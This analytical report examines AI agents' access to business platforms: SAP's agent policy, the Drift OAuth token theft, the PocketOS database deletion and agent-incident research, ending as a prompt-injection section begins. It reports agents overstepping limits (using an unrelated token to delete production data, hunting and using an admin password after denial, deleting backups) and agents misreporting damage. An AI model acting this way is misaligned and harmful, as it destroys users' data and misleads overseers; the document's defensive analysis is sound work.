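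SAP's partners are among the most exposed companies, since their add-on products often use undocumented interfaces. Robert Holland, a researcher at SAPinsider, told ERP Today that customers use such interfaces because they return data the published ones don't. A partner that has to switch may need to rewrite its product or drop a function. DSAG asked for more time, and SAP has given users of ODP-RFC until the end of the year.

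DSAG wanted transparent prices and a published definition of fair use. Klein's promise covers access to data, but not what SAP may charge for the routes agents must take. Forrester noted in May that SAP was offering Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, and connections between agents free until 31 December 2026, but had not published prices for 2027. The policy also sets no threshold for "large-scale" extraction. Forrester advised customers to get prices, thresholds and protection for existing connections in writing before they renew.

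Customers have in mind a 2017 case in which a British judge ruled against the drinks company Diageo in a dispute with SAP over more than 54 million pounds, because people had reached SAP data indirectly through Salesforce software. According to Techzine, a technology news site, SAP introduced a new pricing model for indirect access the following year. An agent that reads SAP data on behalf of 200 employees raises a similar question about who is using the software.

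### From Joule alone to several routes

SAP's account of the routes it endorses changed considerably during 2026. In May, at the company's Sapphire conference, chief customer officer Thomas Saueressig told Techzine that agents could access SAP's systems only by using A2A to hand their task to Joule, SAP's AI assistant, which would then carry it out.

Techzine objected that two models would have to interpret every request. In the invoice example, the manufacturer's agent would decide to post 11,400 euros and describe this to Joule, which would work out the steps again. That adds cost and delay, and Joule could misunderstand the request. The customer's policy check could examine the request before it left and the result afterwards, but not necessarily the calls in between. Saueressig answered that rule-based work should use ordinary automation through the public APIs. But Techzine pointed out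 that if an outside agent starts that work, the policy doesn't let it call the API.

How much this matters depends on how many customers want to use Joule. Techzine cites a DSAG survey in which 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig disputed the survey because fewer than 100 organisations took part.

At the webinar on 30 June, SAP presented its MCP Gateway as another way to give outside agents access. The gateway turns a customer's existing APIs into tools that these agents can call. Each agent registers and gets its own credentials with a limited scope. The gateway can cap each agent's traffic, and the customer can see which agents use which tools. In a live demonstration, an agent reviewed a purchase order and flagged an inactive supplier. About 20 customers had tested the gateway by then, but none had gone live on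 the general release.

With the gateway, the outside agent again plans and selects its own calls, which clause 2.2.2 prohibits unless it uses an endorsed route. SAP had shown that it could limit load and identify callers without sending every task through Joule. The gateway is part of the two higher editions of SAP's Integration Suite, so customers without either edition would have to buy one.

SAP also said in the webinar that customers may use MCP servers from other suppliers at their own risk. The slides list third-party MCP access among SAP's reference architectures, which are published designs for customers to follow. Customers can argue that a server built to that design uses an endorsed route, but one that departs from it may count as a prohibited gateway.

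The Agent Gateway, a separate product for the A2A route, was not yet available in June. By 30 October, chief technology officer Philipp Herzig was describing it as a working product with "full interoperability", Tredger (2026) reported in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*. Herzig also described a hub where companies can list SAP and non-SAP agents and check their compliance. In November, Lane (2026), in *SAP Published An A2A Agent. Here Is How Oracle And Salesforce Compare*, counted SAP among the companies that publish an agent card, A2A's public description of an agent.

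### What an outside agent may do now

SAP widened the routes through its products and guidance, and clause 2.2.2 still stands as the company published it in April. Together, the policy, the slides and the webinar give the following position:

| Route into SAP | Position under the policy | What chooses the SAP calls |
|---|---|---|
| Hand a task to Joule over A2A | Endorsed, and preferred by SAP | SAP's agent |
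| Call tools through SAP's MCP Gateway | Endorsed | The outside agent, from the tools on offer |
| Call tools through another MCP server | Allowed at the customer's own risk | The outside agent |
| Call a published API directly | Prohibited | The outside agent |
| Call SAP's APIs through the customer's own code | Prohibited if the code serves to get round the rule on agents | The outside agent |
| Work through SAP's screens | Disputed | The outside agent |

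For order 4711, the manufacturer could give its agent two tools through the MCP Gateway, one to read purchase orders and one to post invoices. The agent could then do steps 2 and 6 much as before, with an additional log of each call. It could not keep its direct connection to the API, even if that connection had the same permissions.

Most companies will notice little effect from SAP's API policy for now, according to *SAP API Policy* (2026), a briefing from the SAP partner All for One. All for One advises them to find out which interfaces they depend on and to start with the critical ones, since a data flow that planning, sales and production all use matters more than a monthly side report.

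### Charging for access: ServiceNow and Workday

Software vendors have traditionally charged per employee, but an agent can make thousands of calls without adding an employee. ServiceNow, whose platform handles IT tickets and other internal requests, responded by charging for what agents do. In May 2026 it introduced Action Fabric, a layer through which outside agents can read data and run workflows. According to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*, customers pay for each operation an agent completes. Anthropic's Claude was the first outside AI product to connect. A JPMorgan analyst described the charge as effectively a tax on using outside agents with data that customers already store in ServiceNow.

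Reports differ on whether outside agents can avoid metered access to ServiceNow. *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* (Carey, 2026) calls Action Fabric a mandatory layer for these agents. Techzine reports that ServiceNow doesn't block direct API access and treats the product as a sign of openness. Customers would need to check their own contracts to find out which applies.

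Metered pricing gives customers more freedom than a ban, but it makes their bills harder to predict. Opening a ticket, adding a comment and closing it could count as three operations, and an agent that repeats failed steps could cost more than one that works cleanly. A usage cap avoids that uncertainty. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, limits use of its MCP server to 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, with exceptions. An agent that used the full daily allowance would reach the monthly limit in ten days.

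Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, had made less progress. Its chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, had said that charging for agents' access offered considerable financial upside, but by 12 May the company had not announced a product or a price.

### The Salesforce demonstration

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records and competes with SAP in business AI. In autumn 2026, it showed a conference audience an agent that entered suppliers in an SAP system on its own. The Slovenian magazine Monitor reported the resulting dispute on 2 October in *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* ("The battle for the user experience moves to AI"). Salesforce said in its defence that the agent had used service accounts to work through the ordinary user interface, as an employee would, and had not called protected interfaces directly. According to Monitor,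 some experts saw an obvious breach of the spirit of SAP's policy, while others saw a grey area.

The policy's wording supports both readings. It covers APIs, extensions and "related data transmission interfaces", and a screen designed for people is not obviously any of these. But a browser usually gets the data it displays by sending requests to interfaces on the server, some of which may be unpublished. The policy also forbids circumventing its controls through "impersonation techniques, or similar mechanisms". SAP could argue that this covers an agent posing as a user. Salesforce could answer that software robots have worked through other programs' screens for years.

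The contract determines whether the agent may do this, but stopping it would be technically difficult for SAP. The platform receives clicks and entries from an account with permission to create suppliers. It might detect a machine by its speed, but conventional software robots are fast too. SAP can block ODP-RFC because every call to that interface looks the same to the software, but an agent's entry of a supplier may be indistinguishable from a clerk's.

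The screen route also has weaker safeguards than the MCP Gateway. The agent can use every screen its account can open, and the log records the service account but not that a model chose the entry. Supplier records contain bank details, so a false record can lead the company to pay a fraudster. A company that let an agent enter suppliers this way would need a human release step like the one in Microsoft's Payables Agent.

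Salesforce's developer terms state that agents should use the interfaces Salesforce makes for them, where these exist, instead of more general APIs or other companies' products. The wording is milder than SAP's prohibition, and Salesforce offers more than 60 MCP tools that any compatible agent can call. However, LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) found that the ready-made interfaces Salesforce sells alongside these tools create a form of lock-in.

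### Does a right to data include a right to let any agent act on it?

The argument for letting the customer choose which agents to use is that it already makes similar choices. The manufacturer decides which employees may post invoices, and SAP has no say in whom it hires. The manufacturer may also let a script post them. An agent limited to a clerk's rights can do only what the clerk could already do in the system, so it seems the manufacturer should choose the agent too.

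SAP can reply that owning records is different from using the software that holds them. Its policy does not affect any legal duty to let customers export data, for instance when they switch vendors. The manufacturer could export its purchase orders and let any agent read the copy. But an invoice entered in the copy would not be in the manufacturer's books. To post it there, the agent has to run SAP's software, often on SAP's computers, and SAP may reasonably attach conditions to that.

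A right to the data therefore doesn't by itself include a right to let any agent act on it. But concerns about load and security only justify conditions that apply to every caller, such as rate limits, separate credentials and a record of each call, so they aren't a reason to give a careful outside agent fewer rights than Joule.

That difference depends on SAP's claim to the structure of the data, which is hard to separate from the data itself. Majumdar gives the example of an agent that learns that an order's net value is meaningful only together with its currency. The manufacturer's agent needs this knowledge to compare 11,400 euros on the order with 12,400 on the invoice. SAP has a stronger claim against a rival that uses an agent to copy SAP's data model for a competing product, but another clause of the policy already prohibits using the APIs for competitive analysis.

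## The Salesloft Drift breach: stolen credentials from an AI chat product

One of SAP's arguments against outside agents was that a compromised connector can misuse whatever access it has. In August 2025, thieves used stolen credentials from Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, to copy customer records from the Salesforce systems that other companies had connected to it. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had bought Drift the year before, according to the news site The Record.

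### Why Drift held standing access

Drift answers visitors to a company's website and passes the results to the sales staff. According to an undated answer in G2's *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?*, Drift exchanged leads, contacts, conversations and meetings with Salesforce, and could read but not change accounts and sales opportunities. If a visitor asks about prices at night, Drift has to look up the visitor's company and save the conversation while no employee is signed in.

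OAuth uses two credentials to keep Drift connected to Salesforce after an administrator signs in once and approves the connection. Salesforce gives Drift an access token, which works for one session, and a refresh token. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a refresh token as a credential for obtaining new access tokens "without prompting the user". When a session ends, Drift sends Salesforce the refresh token and receives a new access token.

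An older version of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* describes a default setting that kept a refresh token valid until a user or administrator revoked it. One approval could therefore give standing access for years. A thief who copies the token needs no password or second sign-in factor.

Vendors have a practical reason to want long-lived tokens, because an expired connection stops working until someone at the customer renews it. Conga tells users of its document-signing product to keep the refresh token valid until revoked, because the product may otherwise disconnect. It also tells them to relax Salesforce's restrictions on network addresses, because Conga's own address changes.

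### How the thieves obtained the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections.

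In early September, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into GitHub or how they moved from there to AWS. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, partly explains the move to AWS. The intruders used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, and copied code and the secrets in environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One of those secrets may have given access to AWS, but the summary doesn't make that connection or explain how the intruders first got into GitHub.

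Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). This meant they did not have to break into each customer separately.

### The thefts and the shutdown

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published Google's account of the campaign on 26 August and extended it two days later. Together with Salesloft's notices and CyberScoop's reporting, it gives this sequence:

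- **8 to 18 August:** The thieves copied data from many companies' Salesforce systems, using a program to automate the work. Both dates are approximate limits, since Google describes the campaign as starting as early as the 8th and lasting at least until the 18th.
- **9 August:** They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through a separate product, Drift Email. Google confirmed this only on 28 August.
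- **19 August:** Salesloft issued its first alert and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce.
- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. According to Google, the attacks then stopped.
- **28 August:** Google advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had previously told customers without a Salesforce connection that the incident did not affect them.
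- **5 September:** Salesloft took Drift offline. The chat product returned on 16 September, with some of its connections still switched off.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of only "a small number of customers". The confirmed victims included several security companies. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reported that the company lost mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic support data, and that its products were unaffected.

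The type of credential determined who had to act. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens for all customers at once by changing keys that it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each product.

Cutting off access also disrupted legitimate work. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product too, although Mandiant found no sign of compromise there beyond limited reconnaissance. Customers could not use sales forecasts until the connection returned on 7 September. During that time, Salesloft's AI agent for summarising deals worked from the last data it had received, so it could keep producing plausible answers from week-old records.

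### What the thieves took from Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, used Salesforce to handle customer support and Drift to let visitors contact the company. According to its reconstruction of the theft (Cloudflare, 2025), an intruder first used Drift's credential to enter its Salesforce system at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next few days, the intruder explored how Cloudflare stored its support cases and how many it had.

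On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of the support cases in 202 seconds, from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare's staff could still reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. The copied text included contact details, subject lines and correspondence, but no attachments.

The correspondence mattered most because a customer who needs help with a fault may paste a password or key into a ticket, even though Cloudflare doesn't ask for one. Suppose a shop's engineer pastes in an API token for the shop's Cloudflare account. Anyone who can read the ticket through Drift's connection to Salesforce can then use the token, even though Drift has no connection to that account. The engineer's access to Cloudflare is now available through Salesforce, although neither system's administrator granted it.

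After each theft, the thieves searched the data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that these credentials were the campaign's main target. Three days before Cloudflare's own breach began, the same intruder tested an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish its origin, but suggested that it might have come from an earlier Drift victim.

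An earlier breach had already shown the danger of credentials stolen from a vendor. In 2023, an intruder entered the support system of the identity provider Okta, where customers had uploaded files containing session tokens, which keep a user signed in. The intruder used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers, according to Okta (2023).

Cloudflare learned of its breach on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Its clean-up had three parts:

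- It removed the source of access. Staff disabled the Drift account, revoked its credentials and deleted all Salesloft software and browser extensions.
- It replaced credentials that the thieves might reach next. Staff disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, reconnected them one by one with new secrets, and began to change those secrets weekly.
- It searched the stolen text. Staff wrote software to look for strings that resembled Cloudflare credentials, found 104 API tokens and replaced them all. They saw no suspicious use of any of the tokens.

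Cloudflare could replace only the credentials it had issued. If a ticket contained a password for another company's product, the customer had to change it, so Cloudflare urged customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared through support. Cloudflare formally notified customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

### Many customers' access in one place

People stole these credentials and used them with ordinary software, and no AI agent chose a harmful action. The thieves could have done the same if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens. The breach is therefore not evidence about the reliability of language models, unlike the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent misused a valid token. It is relevant to agents that work across platforms because they need the same kind of access, and a company that sells them collects that access from every customer.

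Customers usually assess a connection by what it can reach in their own systems. But the more customers a vendor has, the more a thief gains by breaking into it. If 700 companies each accept a modest risk, the vendor holds 700 sets of credentials behind the same defences, and one weak internal password may expose them all.

Similar breaches followed. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed. In June 2026, an attacker stole tokens from Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. The attacker apparently got in with a credential that Klue had created for an experimental connection and never switched off, according to an investigation by one of the victims, reported in *Klue Confirms Breach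 Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, said in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the stolen tokens were for connections with Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and several other products.

### Which controls would have reduced the loss

Shorter token lifetimes would have limited how long the thieves could keep returning, but not how much data they could take in one session. Salesforce recommends access tokens that expire after 15 minutes and refresh tokens that expire within 90 days. The whole export of Cloudflare's data took less than four minutes, so it would have fitted within a single 15-minute session.

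With refresh token rotation, Salesforce replaces the refresh token and cancels the old one each time an application obtains a new access token. A thief's copy would stop working once Drift renewed its access, and if the thief renewed first, Drift's copy would fail, which could alert Salesloft. Rotation might have interrupted the five days of preparation at Cloudflare, unless the thieves could go back to Drift's servers for the latest token. A limit on unused tokens would have helped only customers who had stopped using Drift and forgotten to disconnect it.

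Narrower scopes could have prevented the most serious part of Cloudflare's loss. The data listed in the G2 answer doesn't include support cases. If Cloudflare didn't need them for Drift either, it could have connected Drift through an account without permission to read cases, and the thieves would not have obtained the 104 API tokens. Names and telephone numbers would still have been exposed, because a sales chatbot needs contacts. The damage to email was smaller because the thieves could enter only the individual Google accounts connected to Drift, not others in the same company. Sophos (2025), another security company, had the narrowest arrangement because it used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce.

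The best evidence is for restricting where a token works. Okta used Drift with Salesforce, and the thieves also tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce system. The attempt failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Drift had published its addresses before the attack, so other customers could have set the same limit and protected their contacts and support cases. However, Okta describes the set-up as a significant effort and notes that many platforms don't offer the option. An intruder who controls the vendor's own servers may also be able to connect from an approved address.

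A cryptographic key can instead tie a token to one program. Okta recommends a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the program must prove with each request that it has the matching key, so a thief cannot use a copied token without the key. The protection would have failed if Drift had stored the keys with the tokens and the thieves had taken both.

Salesforce has since made several of these controls compulsory. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires partners with applications used by more than two customers to adopt rotation, a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens and a list of approved addresses. Each partner sets its list once, so protection no longer depends on hundreds of customers setting their own. The list applies when a program uses a refresh token, so a stolen access token may still work from an unapproved address until it expires.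 The published deadline was 11 May 2026, but Lightico (2026), a partner, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules by 25 June. Klue discovered its breach between those two dates.

Alerts on bulk exports would mainly have helped people respond sooner. Darktrace, which sells software for detecting unusual activity, saw the campaign at two customers. The company's *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes how its software flagged a Drift login from an unfamiliar address and a suspicious deletion at one customer, then proposed disabling the account. That customer's settings required a person to confirm the step. At the second customer, the attacker went from login to deletion in less than a minute, too fast for anyone to confirm a response. To stop an export that fast, the platform would have to block it automatically or cap its size, which could interrupt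 a legitimate transfer.

An alert on the first unfamiliar login would have been more useful to Cloudflare, where the intruder entered four and a half days before the export. It could also have protected other companies, because Salesloft and Salesforce could end the attacks everywhere by revoking Drift's tokens. They did so 12 days after the first known thefts, so a customer who noticed the intrusion on 8 August and reported it could have spared most of the later victims.

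## The PocketOS deletion: an agent uses a valid credential destructively

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS found a valid token in the company's files and used it to delete the company's main database. Unlike the tokens used in the Drift breach, this one had not been stolen. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, responded on its blog within days.

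### What happened on 24 April

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach production, the live system that customers use.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway.

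2. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.

3. It sent a single request to Railway's API, with the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume.

4. That volume held the production database. Railway deleted it, and the backups of the volume disappeared too. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

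Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. These records replaced part of the missing data, but they no longer matched the restored database. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, who had no account in PocketOS.

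Sources disagree about the date. Crane wrote on a Saturday about the previous afternoon and described 23 April as the day before the incident, which puts the incident on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026) says "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The full outage lasted less than 30 hours, though nobody has published its exact length. The often-repeated figure of a 30-hour outage appears in an AI-generated summary on the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* page. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then the service was running again on the old backup. The most recent three months of data were missing for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of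 AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, about three days after the deletion.

### The founder's account and Railway's

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the request but disagrees about some of the circumstances.

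| | Crane, PocketOS | Abdelwahab, Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the token | Every token has full access, with no limits by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access available |
| Warnings | None when he created the token, and none before the deletion | The token page did not make the right choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway kept them on the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate off-site backups |
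| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered the database with all its data |

Railway has four levels of access. PocketOS's token was an account token, which reaches everything in every workspace the user belongs to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. With OAuth, an outside application gets only the permissions a user has granted.

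Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens were equally powerful. But the first three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab describes finer permissions only for OAuth. So Crane seems right that an ordinary token for managing domains could also delete volumes wherever it was valid.

Railway's documentation did contain warnings, including one, quoted by Crane, that wiping a volume deletes all backups. But a developer who needs a token for domain names has little reason to read the page about volumes, so the person creating the token was unlikely to see that warning.

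The two accounts also differ on whether the deletion destroyed the backups or only hid them. The documentation supports Crane, and Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway restored. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) attributes the recovery to the provider's own backups. The security company Cyera states in its analysis that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but this conflicts with Railway's account and Crane's message of 27 April.

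### Why Railway accepted the request

Railway's API checked that the token was valid and carried out the operation, as it would for a company's automatic deployment script. The request contained nothing about the agent's task, so the API could not detect that the agent was supposed to be working on staging. Crane had created the token, so the request carried his authority.

Railway's API did not have the 48-hour delay that let dashboard users reverse a volume deletion. The dashboard asked for confirmation, scheduled the deletion and emailed a link for restoring the volume.

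Railway already knew that API deletions, which had no delay, could cause permanent data loss. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer found two volumes attached to the same database service and deleted the wrong one through the API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked whether Railway had even a low-level copy from its own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the API documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply didn't mention the off-site backups that Abdelwahab described two weeks later. The customer's post doesn't mention an agent. A person can make the same mistake, so the missing delay was dangerous for any caller.

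Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay because of the PocketOS deletion, according to the company's *Changelog #0288*. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to make the access levels clearer when users create tokens.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. He concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" this way, but it can still misuse a permitted tool. The server also protects a company only if the agent has no other access to Railway. PocketOS's agent found a token on disk and called the API directly, which it could have done even with the MCP server installed.

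### Which safeguards would have prevented the deletion

PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor's own instructions warned against destructive commands. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, a June 2026 paper on insuring losses caused by AI, attributes the failure to two points where no technical barrier enforced the rules: the agent could read a powerful token, and one deletion reached both the data and the backups. Separate environments, a token with narrow enough permissions, or a well-placed approval gate could have prevented the deletion. Delayed deletion and independent backups would only have limited the damage.

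PocketOS had separated staging from production, but an agent working on staging could still read a token that was valid for both. If the company had kept staging in its own Railway account and kept production credentials off the agent's machine, the agent could not have deleted the production volume.

An experiment based on a similar accident supports this. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a freeze on changes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated the accident offline with synthetic data. The project's automated tests used the production database, so an agent that ran them to check its work wiped a table of 1,206 records. Five models did this in about half of the sessions. In an otherwise identical project whose tests used a temporary database, the records survived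 all 15 sessions.

The company needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. A token limited to staging would also have prevented the deletion, but this token was for managing domains. If any of those domains belonged to production, the company would have needed a token with production access, and one limited only by environment could still have deleted the database.

Kaya and colleagues measured how much such limits help by giving small open-weight models database tasks containing hazards, first with the standard account and then with the restricted one that the database's makers recommend. On Valkey, the restriction cut the number of trials that lost original records from 48 of 432 to 0, because nearly all the losses came from commands that emptied a whole database, which the restricted account could not run. On PostgreSQL, the number stayed at 21 of 432, because the agents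 did the damage by deleting individual rows, which an application normally needs permission to do.

Restrictions can also lead an agent to look for a stronger credential. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the database tables. Agents working under restricted accounts found it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had denied them a request. These models are much weaker than the one PocketOS used, so the frequency may not carry over, but the PocketOS agent followed the same sequence. Giving an agent a narrow token protects a company only if the agent can't find a broader one.

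**An approval gate.** A person asked to approve deleting a production volume during a staging task would probably have refused if the request had shown what the volume contained. The reviewer could not have learned this from an ID alone. One form of confirmation Crane proposes is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. Approval by text message is safer, provided the agent can't read the messages.

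In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, none of the 135 sessions with a confirmation step ended in harm. The approver was a program that accepted only actions requested in the task and, unlike a developer, could not tire of reviewing them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, although their agents could reach production databases.

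**Delayed deletion.** With the 48-hour delay in place, the agent's request would still have cut users off from the database, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have restored it. The customer of 13 April could have done the same. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. ClickHouse, one of the databases in the study by Kaya and colleagues, by default lets users restore a dropped table for 480 seconds, which is too short if an agent works overnight. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites records inside one.

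Cassandra, another database in that study, takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Agents destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 trials with the standard account, and the researchers recovered all of it seconds after each mistake, before anybody had entered new data. After restoring its database, a running business would still have to decide what to do about actions taken on other platforms since the deletion, such as payments.

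An independent backup has to be beyond the reach of the agent's credentials. PocketOS's usable backup survived because it was outside the volume, but it was three months old. A nightly copy with another provider would have limited the loss to about a day. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud together with its automatic snapshots, and the data was recovered only because Amazon's support staff held another snapshot. Agents may even choose to delete the backup. When Kaya and colleagues told their agents that a disk was nearly full, some dropped the backup copy of the orders table as the easiest way to free space.

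### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a confession.

The model generated this answer from the text available to it, which included the question, the rules and the record of the session. The parts about the rules and the command can be checked against the files and logs, but the part about the guess can't, and it is not evidence of what led to the deletion. The model may have produced a plausible reason because Crane asked for one. The list of broken rules is also imprecise, because the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, but the agent had called a hosting company's API.

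Agents' accounts of their own actions are often wrong. In replications by Wang and colleagues, the final message of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. After the Replit deletion, the agent told SaaStr's founder that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

Wang and colleagues therefore rerun the session with one thing changed and ignore the agent's stated reason. For a set of accidents that the models often repeated, they added a note after each tool's output naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models did so in at most 62% of theirs. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the rule in the user's message left it at 67% to 80%.

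Researchers could test the PocketOS agent's "guess" the same way, by repeating the task with a note that the volume holds production data. The result also suggests a simple improvement for platforms. An API could respond to a first deletion request by describing what the caller is about to destroy, and delete it only on a second request. This would help with agents that overlook a hazard, but less with those that see it and continue, as two of the five models often did.

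### How common are such accidents?

PocketOS is one of 188 cases that Cyera, which sells data-security software, collected in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). In each case, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including the 188.

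The largest group is deletions of data or code, nearly always by coding agents that could run destructive commands without confirmation. The report gives 65 such cases in its text and 69 in its chart. The three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one, but the report doesn't explain this. The figures are good enough to show that PocketOS was a typical accident, but not to make precise comparisons.

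Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject. Two months later it launched Agent Guardian, a product for controlling agents, and promoted it with a series of articles that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). Even so, Cyera's main recommendation, a gate before irreversible actions, is sensible and agrees with the independent experiments.

The collection of 188 accidents can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that dramatic public cases are over-represented. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents getting more freedom to act. Growing use of agents and growing press interest would produce the same rise.

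Other collections have different totals because they use different selection criteria. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 cases of real-world harm reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 62 involved no attacker and 32 were data losses. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

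Press reports can also be wrong about who was at fault. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues checked the sources and found that the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the loss to human error. Still, more accidents like the PocketOS deletion have followed. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

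Across 108 replications, the five models in the study by Wang and colleagues repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent. The researchers set up every one of those sessions around a known hazard, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower. A better estimate would count failures in ordinary sessions, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) does for 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. In one of them, repeated changes to a sign-in system destroyed user data. These sessions come from software development, where a developer is usually watching, so they are a poor guide to an agent that posts invoices on its own.

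## A financial-report workflow exposed to hostile text

The harm to PocketOS was unintentional, but an attacker can cause similar damage by planting text where an agent will read it, without stealing a password or token. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of prompt injection in a workflow that prepares a company's quarterly financial report, and proposes a defence.

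### Where outside text enters the workflow

Two agents share the work. The Control Agent runs the process, and the Data Agent fetches records and writes the draft.

1. A calendar event starts the run with instructions that an employee has confirmed. The Control Agent asks the Data Agent for a report.
2. The Data Agent reads the general ledger, the payroll and the tax records.
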